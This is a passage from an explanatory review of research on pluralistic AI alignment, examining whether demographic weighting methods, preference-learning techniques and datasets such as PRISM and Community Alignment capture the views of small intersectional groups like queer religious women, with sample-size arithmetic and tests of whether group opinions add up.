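weight of a group = *P*(age and gender) × *P*(education) × *P*(religion)

If 20% of a population were men with a given education and 5% were Muslim, Muslim men with that education would get a weight of 1%. The formula assumes that religion is unrelated to the other attributes. If a country's Muslims are younger than its Christians, for example, it gives older Muslims too much weight. The researchers chose the formula because only marginal figures are available in a common form across countries, and they state that it doesn't recover the true size of intersections.

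Multiplying also creates combinations that hardly exist, so a language model filters them out. Given a country and a combination, the model answers yes or no to whether the combination "is likely to exist in the real population". Across the main test, 1.78 million combinations had a weight above zero, and the filter removed nearly half of them. This saves computing time, but Wu and colleagues warn that the filter "can exclude valid minority intersections".

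Their own worked example, a question put to Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, seems to contain a serious case of this. Four of the 29 groups left after filtering are Muslim, and all four consist of people aged 15 to 64 without higher education. The filtering has therefore removed every Muslim graduate and every Muslim aged 65 or over.

According to the printed weights, Muslims began with 5.9% of the total weight, and the filter removed about three-fifths of that, leaving 2.4%. Size doesn't explain which groups were dropped, since working-age Muslim men with higher education had a weight of 1.0% and were removed, while those with upper-secondary education had 0.8% and stayed. Belgium has Muslim graduates and Muslim pensioners, so a more likely explanation is that these combinations didn't match how the language model represents a typical Belgian Muslim.

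For each remaining group, a language model generates a typical person and one to three opinions that person might hold. It then estimates an answer distribution for each opinion, and the method averages these distributions within the group. A queer Muslim woman could influence the result only if one of those few opinions resembled hers. Since the prompt asks for highly plausible opinions, a view that is rare in her group is unlikely to appear.

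Despite these problems, Demographic Pluralism estimated national opinion better than its main rival, Modular Pluralism, the method from the first section that uses a fixed set of community models. In this comparison, Modular Pluralism produced one answer distribution for each broad community, with no variation inside the community, and averaged these distributions equally. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They measured the distance between predicted and real answers, where zero is a perfect match. Across four language models and two sets of questions, this distance was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller with Demographic Pluralism than with Modular Pluralism.

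The intersections account for only part of the method's improvement. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had an error of 0.268. The error rose to 0.306 when the researchers removed the demographic groups but still generated several opinions per country, and to 0.385 when they kept the groups but allowed only one opinion for each. So generating one opinion for each of dozens of intersections was worse than generating several for the country as a whole. This held for all four models on the main test, but not on a smaller set of health questions.

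Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by estimated size. For the same model, the error was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with size weights, probably because predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, which have less influence under equal weighting. But equal weights don't reflect the makeup of a population. In the Belgian example, they would give Muslims 14% of the influence, over twice their original share. The smallest group, which has 0.015% of the weight by estimated size, would count as much as working-age Christian men with higher education, who have 11%. The researchers say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

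### Choosing which disagreements to learn from

A developer can also try to teach a model only what is distinctive about a group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. It uses data from PRISM, in which people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the replies.

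They started from a general-purpose reward model, which they call the global model, and used it in two ways. First, they filtered each country's data by removing pairs of replies where the global model agreed with the human rater. Second, they gave the remaining pairs different weights:

weight = min(1, e^((*r*₊ − *r*₋)/*β*))

Here *r*₊ is the global model's score for the reply the rater preferred, *r*₋ is its score for the reply the rater rejected, and *β* is a setting close to 1. If the global model scores the rejected reply 0.3 points higher than the preferred one, the pair has a weight of 0.74. If the gap is 1.4 points, the weight is 0.25.

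Oh and colleagues chose this design partly because removing the pairs that everybody agrees on leaves less data to train on. They also thought sharp disagreements were more likely to be mistakes, and some involve offensive or broken replies. One of the most extreme examples was an answer about slicing a cheesecake that turned into computer code. Finally, they wanted to avoid entrenching harmful views in the name of representing a culture.

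Neither step checks whether people within a country agree with one another. Suppose that 100 Chileans face similar choices, and 60 prefer what the global model prefers while 40 prefer the opposite. A strict filter removes the 60, so the Chilean model learns only from the other 40 and reproduces the minority's preference as if it were Chile's. On another topic, the same filter could discard a minority's judgments as generic, if a few Chileans agree with the global model but most of their compatriots don't.

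The weights then reduce the influence of people who disagree with both their compatriots and the global model. The more strongly they disagree with the global model, the less their judgments count, even when the model is wrong. In one example, a user asked how to start learning Japanese and worried about being too old. A Canadian rater preferred a reply that addressed the question. The global model strongly favoured one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were the learner. Most people would probably side with the Canadian, but the formula gives that judgment a weight of about 0.002.

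The results show the tension clearly. The figures are averages over the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models:

| How the country's model was trained | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy where raters disagreed with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's data, unweighted | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
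| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

With the filter alone, the model predicted the country's raters less accurately than a coin toss, as would be expected if it had learned how the country differs from the rest of the world but little of what they share. The weights corrected this, and the tuned version was the most accurate overall. But when raters disagreed with the global model, the tuned version matched their ratings only 29% of the time, hardly more often than a model trained in the ordinary way on all the data.

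Oh and colleagues argue that a higher figure in the last column is not always better, since it can mean that a model has overlearned extreme opinions. This is a fair point, but the method cannot distinguish an extreme opinion from a reasonable one that few people hold. They acknowledge that using whole countries "risks obscuring the views of internal minorities".

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) accounts for disagreements by allowing preferences to be strong in some comparisons and weak in others. Standard DPO predicts raters' choices with the same formula as an ordinary reward model, except that it multiplies the difference between the two replies' scores by a number, *β*, that represents how decisively people choose. It uses the same *β* for every comparison. MixDPO instead learns a range of values for *β* and averages the predicted probability over them.

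MixDPO doesn't need information about who the raters are, which datasets often lack, and it added only about 2% to 10% to training time. In one test on PRISM, another language model preferred MixDPO's replies to a baseline's 62% of the time, compared with 51% for standard DPO's. The same version of MixDPO did worse than standard DPO on an older dataset with less varied raters.

The method has a basic limit for people at an intersection, though. Because *β* is always positive, the model assumes everyone is more likely to choose the reply with the higher score. People can differ in how strongly they prefer an affirming answer to an orthodox one, but the model cannot represent some people preferring the affirming answer and others the orthodox one. It can only represent their disagreement as a weak preference shared by all. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences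 and leave out systematic differences in direction.

### Averages in the final scores

Even if training preserves a person's views, the test of the finished model may average them away. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* scored models by how often they favoured the group's modal answer. A model that gave women in some minority the answer they wanted would score lower whenever that answer differed from the one most women chose. This kind of score can't detect when a model has lost minority views, because it is built from the same modal answers as the training data.

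Imai and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary averages. They measured how much more probable a model made the replies that raters preferred than the ones they rejected, and compared raters with different levels of education. Results tended to be worse for levels with few raters. An average over all comparisons hid this because those raters contributed so little to it. Giving each level equal weight made the problem easier to see. On PRISM, MixDPO improved both this average and the ordinary one.

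Giving groups equal weight in training helps only the groups the developer has listed. If a developer scores education levels, age groups and genders separately, the model can serve older women with little schooling badly while every score looks acceptable. Training methods that focus on the worst-served group have the same limitation, since the developer must first decide which groups to compare.

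Wu and colleagues went further by checking intersections directly. They took individual responses from two large international surveys and worked out how people with each combination of attributes had really answered. This gave them something to compare with 79% of the groups that their method had produced. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the full method with the version that allowed only one opinion per group:

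| Error | One opinion per group | Several opinions per group |
|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | 0.314 | 0.211 |
| Intersections | 0.381 | 0.267 |

Allowing several opinions cut the error for intersections by 30%, almost as much as for whole countries. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't just come from errors cancelling out in national totals. The method was still less accurate for intersections than for countries. Some of the remaining error may come from the surveys, since the real answers of a very small group are uncertain.

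The check could include only groups that had passed the plausibility filter. In the Belgian example, the method made no prediction about a Muslim graduate, so she would not count as an error.

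## How many people stand at each intersection in the datasets?

A developer can learn the preferences of people at an intersection from a dataset only if some of them took part and the dataset records which groups they belong to. PRISM, which two of the methods in the previous section used, identifies raters better than most datasets because it links every rating to a profile of the rater. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online crowdwork platform. All of them filled in a survey, and most went on to chat with models about topics they chose and rate the responses, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

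### What PRISM records

PRISM's survey covered age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country of birth and country of residence. It didn't ask about sexual orientation, so nobody can identify the queer believers among the participants, though there were almost certainly some. Participants also described their values in a few sentences, and some may have mentioned being queer, but scattered mentions can't show how many participants were. Gender and LGBTQ+ identity was a common enough topic to form its own cluster of conversations, so the dataset contains opinions about queer people, but it doesn't show which of those opinions came from queer people.

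Kirk and colleagues compare PRISM with five older feedback studies, three of which recorded sexual orientation. One of the three was Anthropic's, where 28 people supplied over 80% of the feedback. Judging by the percentages, two of those 28 were lesbian or gay and none was bisexual. In the largest of the three, 14% of 533 respondents were lesbian, gay or bisexual. PRISM recorded religion but not sexual orientation, and the comparison has no figures on religion for any of the older studies, so none of these datasets appears to have both.

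PRISM's participants included 757 men, 718 women and 21 non-binary people. About half were non-religious. The rest included 487 Christians, 42 Jews, 31 Muslims, 12 Buddhists, five Hindus and three Sikhs. Participants described their religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the 137 different descriptions into groups. They generally counted anyone who mentioned a religion as belonging to it, so an atheist who identifies culturally as Jewish would be grouped with observant Jews.

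PRISM's published tables count one attribute at a time, so they don't show how many of the Muslim participants were women. One joint figure does appear, for the 50 participants born in the Middle East, of whom 94% came from Israel and 57% were Jewish. Roughly 28 of PRISM's 42 Jewish participants were therefore born in that region, probably nearly all of them in Israel. A developer who trained a model on either PRISM's "Jewish" raters or its "Middle Eastern" raters would be relying largely on Israelis.

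Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test how much it matters who takes part. They drew groups of American participants at random, let each group's ratings decide which existing model was best, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population liked less. When 100 men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off than when a representative 100 chose. When 100 white people chose, the overall average rating seemed to go up, but non-white participants were worse off.

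This is good evidence that an improved average can hide a loss for a minority, although some of the effect may come from groups talking to the models about different things. But the experiment divided Americans by gender, race and age separately, so it can't show how non-white women fared under any of these juries. Kirk and colleagues list "the curse of dimensionality (or intersectionality)" among their limitations and say they had too few people to test so many sparse combinations. Even the model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others, so any single model will leave some people dissatisfied, whoever selects it.

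### What Community Alignment records

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The published breakdowns cover age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, but not religion or sexual orientation, so a queer religious woman is even harder to find in this dataset than in PRISM.

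"Ethnicity" also means different things in different countries. Official figures on ethnicity are scarce in France and Italy, so the researchers used immigration status instead. A Black woman whose family has lived in France for generations would presumably count as a non-immigrant, along with most white French women.

For each country, the researchers also selected a subset of annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match a target population. These subsets contain 2,215 people in total. With a few exceptions among older people, every category is within five percentage points of its target. A group that makes up less than 5% of the target could therefore have no members in the subset and still be within that margin.

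The balanced subsets for the United States, France and India include no one who gave their gender as something other than male or female, although the percentages imply that the full samples had about five such people in the United States, two in France and one in India. This was avoidable, since an alternative set of balanced subsets, limited to people who completed at least ten conversations, has about three such people in the United States and two in France. The balancing targets also apply to each attribute separately, so a subset could meet them all with hardly any older women.

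Zhang and colleagues report that recruiting annotators was hard. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Annotators needed some English to read the instructions, which made it harder to recruit people with less education. An older Indian woman with little schooling faces all of these obstacles.

### Preferences that nobody could express

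Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If every candidate reply is secular, religious raters have to pick the least unsuitable one, no matter how many of them are recruited, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer.

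The researchers surveyed 15,000 people across the five countries. Participants chose between replies written to express different values on two dimensions, traditional versus secular and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus "self-expression" (individual autonomy). Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers clustered at the secular and self-expression ends and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

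Sampling four answers from the same model made little difference. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer with traditional values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling and used it to build the Community Alignment dataset.

The choice of candidate answers also affected what a model could learn. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train a small model to prefer traditional answers. When trained on PRISM's original replies, the model beat its untrained version in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. When trained on the more varied replies, it won 81%. A language model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers from that of the raters.

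This kind of variety may still not be enough for a queer believer. The replies in the survey differed along one dimension at a time, but an answer that affirms both her faith and her marriage is traditional on one dimension and self-expressive on the other. A set with one devout reply and one secular reply that affirms her marriage would count as diverse on both dimensions without including the answer she wants. Asking for diverse values might produce that answer, but nobody measured how often it does. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence for the method is weaker than their evidence of the problem, since they tested the method only on these two dimensions.

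Topics can be missing too. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so raters can be compared directly. But the instructions for generating the preset prompts excluded emotional health, politics and civil rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise those subjects in their own prompts, and the guidelines suggested religion and family as possible topics, but usually only one person would then judge the answers. PRISM has the same problem. Its participants wrote 8,011 opening prompts, and only 14 were nearly identical to "Does God exist?"

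### How many participants would be enough?

Suppose that a religion accounts for 5% of participants, that 48% of participants are women and 7% are queer, and that these attributes are independent of each other. A dataset of PRISM's size would then contain about

1,500 × 0.05 × 0.48 × 0.07 = 2.5

queer women of that religion. There would be an 8% chance of having none at all. With three such women, the only possible results for the share who want some answer are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

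The usual formula for the number of people needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The number of people needed is largest when *p* is 50%. At that value, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 96 people. Since the cell makes up 0.168% of participants, a dataset would need about 57,000 participants to include 96 people from the cell. A margin of five points would require about 229,000 participants. These figures assume simple random sampling and that everyone answers the same question.

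Two other sources show how far existing data are from this. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked chatbot answers and wrote criteria for good ones. PRRI's *LGBTQ Webinar Slides* (2026) report on a survey of 22,111 American adults, a very large sample for a poll.

| | Participants | Expected queer women of a 5% religion |
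|---|---|---|
| CoVal | about 1,000 | 1.7 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 6 |
| PRRI survey | 22,111 | 37 |
| Needed for a 10-point margin | 57,000 | 96 |

Applying the same shares to PRISM's actual counts gives about 16 queer Christian women, which means a margin of error of roughly 24 points. It also gives one or two queer Jewish women, one queer Muslim woman, and close to zero queer Hindu or Sikh women.

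PRISM's published tables, leaving out people who preferred not to answer, show how quickly the number of cells grows as attributes are combined:

| Attributes combined | Cells | Participants per cell, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (3) and age (6) | 18 | 83 |
| Plus ethnicity (8) | 144 | 10 |
| Plus religion (11) | 1,584 | 0.9 |
| Plus region of birth (10) | 15,840 | 0.09 |

Adding a yes-or-no question about being queer would double the last figure to 31,680 cells, or about 21 cells per participant. Many of these combinations are rare or non-existent in real life, and participants cluster in the common ones, so the average number of people per cell overstates how many are in a typical small cell.

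In CoVal, the numbers are even smaller for any one prompt, because about 17 people judged each prompt on average. At the assumed shares, a queer woman of the 5% religion would be among the judges for about one prompt in 36. The full version of the dataset would keep any criterion she wrote for a good answer, though no other participant would have seen or rated it. The shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

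Researchers can work with small rater pools or generate preferences from existing surveys instead. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns responses from a values survey of 92 countries into synthetic preference data, drawing on far more countries than PRISM's or Meta's recruiters could cover evenly. But a language model has to predict from survey responses which chatbot answers people would prefer, and researchers can identify an intersection only if the survey recorded the attributes that define it.

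### Why more ratings don't replace more people

Community Alignment's annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, so six queer women of the same religion would supply about 400. That is still a sample of only six people. Although we can learn a lot about one woman from her 67 judgments, they are very little evidence of how many others agree with her.

Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent judgments a set of ratings is worth:

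effective number = *n*·*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number of ratings from each, and *ρ* measures how similar one person's ratings are to each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than ratings from different people, and 1 if they are all the same. If *ρ* is 0.2, which is only an assumption, the 400 ratings are worth about 28 independent ones. The effective number can't exceed *n*/*ρ*, so even a million ratings from each woman would be worth no more than 30 in total, or 12 if *ρ* is 0.5.

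Kirk and colleagues treat data from the same person as related when they calculate uncertainty in their analysis of conversation topics. Hitzig and colleagues do the same when they test whether CoVal's criteria predict people's choices. Developers who count comparisons without making this adjustment will overestimate how much they know about small groups.

Large opinion polls lose precision for related reasons, such as weighting some respondents more than others. PRRI reports a "design effect" of 1.7, meaning that its 22,111 interviews are about as informative as a simple random sample of 13,000.

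Collecting many ratings per person helps a developer build a model for that person, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment this way.

### Minimum-count rules

Even when people at an intersection take part and identify themselves, researchers may not be able to report on them. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work in AI, with help from groups such as Queer in AI and Black in AI, and received 796 complete responses. To protect anonymity, it reported no results for groups of fewer than 30 people, or fewer than 10 within a single employer.

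Twenty-five respondents were trans and six were intersex, so the survey has no separate findings about either group. Another 40 people declined to say whether they were trans. If five of them were trans and had said so, the group would have reached the minimum for separate findings.

The concern for anonymity was reasonable. Many respondents had named their employer and given their role and seniority, so a result based on six intersex people could expose one of them. But the rule excludes the smallest groups first, and every additional attribute makes a group smaller. PRISM's 31 Muslim participants would just meet a minimum of 30, but Muslim women would meet it only if at least 30 of the 31 were women.

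Researchers often merge small groups to reach the minimum size. Abdulsalam and colleagues put gay, lesbian, pansexual, asexual and queer respondents, among others, into one category of 81 people. To study intersections, they reduced every attribute to a majority and a minority. The racial majority consisted of white, East Asian and South Asian respondents, and the gender minority combined women with non-binary people. With these groups, they could show that race made more difference to the experiences of women and gender minorities than to those of men, but they couldn't draw conclusions about Black women specifically, let alone queer Black women.

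Another of their results shows how merging can mislead. Racial minorities made up 29% of the people who reported microaggressions (subtle everyday slights) and 30% of all respondents, which suggests that race made no difference. The researchers found this surprising and suspect that the large number of white women in the sample, many of whom experienced microaggressions because of their gender, hid what happened to other groups.

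Asking about an attribute doesn't guarantee an answer either. More people withheld their sexual orientation than any other attribute, 110 in all. They included 17 of the 89 Black respondents (19%) and 18 of the 314 white respondents (6%). People whose employers were in Africa were also more likely than average to withhold it. Fewer than 30 people in each group withheld it, so the researchers could do little more than note the pattern. If some of the people who withheld it were queer, the survey undercounts queer Black people more than queer white people.

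### How many religious LGBT people are there?

An intersection with two or three people in a dataset can include a great many people outside it. The best-known estimate of how many LGBT adults in the United States are religious comes from *Religiosity Among LGBT Adults in the US* (Conron, Goldberg and O'Neill, 2020), which draws on Gallup's daily telephone survey. The Williams Institute, the UCLA research centre that published it, puts the number at 5.3 million. *Nearly Half of LGBTQ Adults in U.S. Are Religious, Including Many Catholics* (New Ways Ministry, 2020) cites the report's finding that 46.7% of LGBT adults were religious. This includes the 19.7% of LGBT adults, or about 2.2 million people, who were highly religious, meaning that religion was important in their daily lives and they attended services weekly or almost weekly. Black and older LGBT adults, and those living in the South,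 were the most likely to be religious.

A more recent Pew Research Center analysis found that 48% of LGBT Americans identify with a religion. This is a different measure, since people can identify with a religion without practising it. myGwork's *Less than half of LGBTQ+ Americans identify with a religion* (2025) gives Pew's figure for other adults as 73%.

These figures let us check the assumptions in the sample-size calculation. The 7% share looks too low for American women, of whom 10.5% identified as LGBTQ+ in Gallup's 2025 interviews, according to the radio station WHMI. The calculation also wrongly assumes that being LGBTQ+ is independent of having a religion, when LGBTQ+ people are less likely to have one. If 48% of LGBTQ+ women and 73% of other women have a religion, LGBTQ+ women make up about 7% of religious women. The two errors therefore nearly cancel out, at least for the United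 States and for religion in general. The share will differ between religions, and it varies widely with age. Among American adults, 23% of those under 30 identify as LGBTQ+, compared with 2.3% of those 65 and over.

With enough effort, pollsters can reach religious LGBTQ people. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 3,959 LGBTQ adults by combining three survey panels. If 48% of them had a religion, the survey included about 1,900 religious LGBTQ people, more than all the participants in PRISM.

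PRISM probably includes some religious LGBTQ+ people, but nobody can tell which ratings are theirs. If 9% of its 338 US-born participants are LGBTQ+, as Gallup estimates for American adults, and 48% of those have a religion, then about 15 of the 338 are both.

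## Do people at intersections hold views that their separate groups fail to predict?

Missing data on a small intersection matters less if a developer can estimate its members' views by adding up the separate effects of the larger groups they belong to. If belonging to one group greatly changes the effect of belonging to another, the developer needs data from the members themselves. Researchers have looked for these interactions in ratings of AI outputs, opinion polls and health surveys, and their conclusions seem contradictory.

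### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

In an early study of AI ratings, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) had 252 people in the United States and India judge 1,340 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation for many kinds of harm, and if a rater found any, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

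In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded cheerfully. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. But raw gaps like this can mix up race with age, gender or a few unusually strict raters. The researchers therefore used Bayesian multilevel models, which give every rater and every conversation a separate baseline and attach a probability to each estimate. They compared two main versions:

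additive: rating ~ race + gender + age + education + baselines

intersectional: rating ~ race × (gender + age + education) + baselines

The multiplication sign lets the effect of gender, for example, differ between races. The model includes interactions only for pairs that include race, so it would miss an interaction between gender and age, or anything specific to young Black women.

Race alone made no clear difference to the ratings once the model accounted for the other attributes, except in a mixed "Other" group of seven people. Race combined with gender did make a difference. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a conversation as unsafe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. But the models did not include country, and many of the South Asian raters presumably lived in India, so some of the apparent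 effect of being a South Asian woman may be an effect of living there.

The effect of race also seemed to depend on the severity of the conversation. Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts considered it benign, and a 53% chance if experts considered it extreme. For White raters, the difference was 11 points. Indigenous raters without a college education were also an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so splitting them by education leaves too few people to provide more than weak evidence.

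Homan and colleagues write that the intersectional models had "roughly the same predictive power" as the additive ones. On the full dataset, the score for predicting unseen ratings improved from −47,374 with the additive model to −47,349 with the intersectional one. Averaged over all the ratings, the intersectional model gave the typical rating a probability only about 0.03% higher than the additive model did.

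This result is weak evidence for additivity because the models already have a baseline for each rater, and most raters judged hundreds of conversations. When a model is fitted to that many judgments from one East Asian woman, her baseline reflects whatever is distinctive about her, including any interaction between her race and gender. Her demographic group then adds almost nothing to the predictions. Predicting the ratings of people who were not in the model's data would be a better test of whether intersections matter.

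### Which groups agree among themselves?

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked at agreement instead. They used the part of the same data known as DICES-350, in which 104 American raters all judged the same 350 conversations, and calculated a "group association index":

GAI = agreement among a group's members / agreement between members and everyone else

They scored each group by comparing agreement among its members, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, to agreement between members and outsiders, measured with a closely related statistic. A score of 1 means members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. A higher score suggests a shared perspective. A score below 1 means members agree with outsiders more than with each other, so the category probably combines people who see things differently.

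White raters as a whole scored 0.91, which wasn't significantly different from 1, but White men scored 1.26 and White women 0.75. The White men were unusually consistent because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Gender alone showed nothing significant either, so someone who checked race and gender separately would have missed this difference between White men and women.

But there were only nine White men. To see whether chance could explain such scores, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the index. Five of the ten combinations of race and gender passed the usual 5% threshold. With many comparisons, some are likely to pass by chance, so the researchers also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Only the score for White men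 still passed. The most extreme score, 0.54 for Asian women, did not pass after the correction, and it also came from nine people.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar split in a much larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media comments were offensive. Raters from the "Sinosphere", roughly China and its cultural neighbours, scored 1.00 on the index overall. Within that region, people aged 30 to 50 (228 raters) scored 0.41 and those over 50 (104 raters) scored 2.23. Both scores remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The over-50s agreed little with each other (0.14), but their index was high because they agreed even less with everyone else (0.06).

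### DIVE's balanced cells

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the DIVE dataset, which avoids the lopsided groups of earlier studies. Its 637 raters are spread almost evenly across 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, with one score for how harmful the image seemed to them and another for how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers used the higher of the two scores to calculate the group association index.

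| GAI | All ethnicities | Black | White | South Asian | East Asian | Latinx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All ages** | | **1.12** | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **GenX (44 and over)** | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Millennial (28–43)** | 1.05 | **1.30** | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| **GenZ (18–27)** | 1.04 | **1.39** | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Only the three scores in bold remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which included tests of combinations with gender. GenZ raters as a whole scored 1.04 and Black raters 1.12, but GenZ Black raters scored about 1.39. Their agreement was 0.33 with one another and 0.24 with everyone else.

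The figures from Rastogi and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that intersections are more cohesive than broad groups. Of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, six scored higher than both of their parent groups, but five scored lower than both, so narrowing a group can evidently leave it with less of a shared view. GenX East Asian and GenX Latinx raters had the lowest scores, at 0.83, although neither was significantly different from 1.

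They also say that groups defined by all three attributes are more cohesive than groups defined by one, but they publish index values only for groups defined by at most two. Each image got only about one rating from each three-attribute group, so agreement within those groups could hardly be measured.

The high score for GenZ Black raters doesn't necessarily show an interaction. If being young and being Black each made people more alert to the same harms, young Black raters would stand out more than either group even if the two effects only added together. Average scores don't suggest such a simple shift by age, since the three generations rated personal harm almost identically, at 0.96 or 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 4. Younger Black raters may instead agree more about *which* images are harmful. The index measures how much a group's members agree, so it can't show what they think or whether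 their views could have been predicted from their separate groups.

### Survey opinions that nearly add up

Rennard and Xypolopoulos directly tested whether adding up the effects of separate groups predicts views at their intersections, as a benchmark for language models that imitate survey respondents. They used 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents and 67 to 128 multiple-choice questions, on subjects including crime, science, the economy, religion and race. They grouped respondents by age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. Requiring at least 20 respondents per group left 31 groups defined by one attribute, 405 by two and 1,355 by three.

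For every question, they calculated how much each group's answers differed from those of the whole population. For example, when asked how much they worried about paying bills, 34% of the population answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning at least $100,000, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. About 22% of these high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

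Most departures were smaller than that. By the same measure, the average was 8.8% for religious groups, 8.0% for racial groups, 7.1% for political parties and 3.9% for men and women.

The researchers then asked how much of each attribute's departure they needed to reproduce the answers of people with both:

departure of both ≈ *α* × departure of first group + *β* × departure of second group

If opinions are perfectly additive, *α* and *β* are both 1. If only one attribute matters, one is 1 and the other is 0. Across pairs with at least 100 respondents, the median of each was 0.95.

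The researchers also tested whether the sum of the two departures matched the direction of the real answers more closely than the better of the two did alone. The sum was closer in only 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons. This test favors the single departure, because choosing the better of two after seeing the result takes advantage of random error in the survey. In a simulated population that was perfectly additive and had the same amount of sampling error, the sum was closer in just 49.3% of comparisons, so real opinions came close to the best possible score.

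Pairs were also about as far from the population as the sum of their separate groups' departures predicted, and if anything very slightly closer. When the researchers applied the additive rule to the separate groups' real answers, its predictions for pairs were off by 6.2% of respondents on average, while two random halves of the same pair differed by about 12%.

That comparison favors the rule, because the people in a pair also belong to both larger groups, so the pair's results and the groups' results share some sampling error. But the rule still did well when the researchers made forecasts from one half of the respondents and checked them against the other half. Its average error was 10.6%, while two halves of the same pair differed by an average of 13.4%.

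### Why additive groups still become more distinctive

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that groups became about 2.5 times more distinctive as the number of attributes rose from one to three. This follows from additivity, although at first it seems to contradict it.

They measured distinctiveness as the squared distance between a group's answers and the population's. If *a* and *b* are the departures of two groups, the squared length of their sum is

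|*a* + *b*|² = |*a*|² + |*b*|² + 2*a*·*b*

The last term is positive if the two departures point in similar directions, negative if they point in opposing directions, and zero if they are unrelated. If the departures are unrelated and equal in size, two attributes produce twice the squared distance of one, and three produce three times as much, even with no interaction between the attributes.

| Attributes | Squared distance from the population | Relative to one attribute | Prediction for equal, unrelated departures |
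|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0082 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 0.0147 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Three | 0.0204 | 2.5 | 3 |

The real increase is a little smaller than in this idealised case, partly because the mix of groups changes from row to row. When each set of three attributes is analysed separately, the median increase is 2.9 times. A squared distance 2.5 times as large means an ordinary distance only about 1.6 times as large.

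Models matched to a single demographic group therefore fall short even if the effects of belonging to each group simply add up. Suppose Catholic women differed from the average by exactly the sum of how Catholics differ and how women differ. A model matched only to Catholics or only to women would still miss much of what distinguishes Catholic women.

### The same pattern in health research

Epidemiologists have studied the question with a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). According to *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* (2026), a study of British health data, Evans and colleagues popularised the intersectional use of multilevel models and Merlo introduced the acronym.

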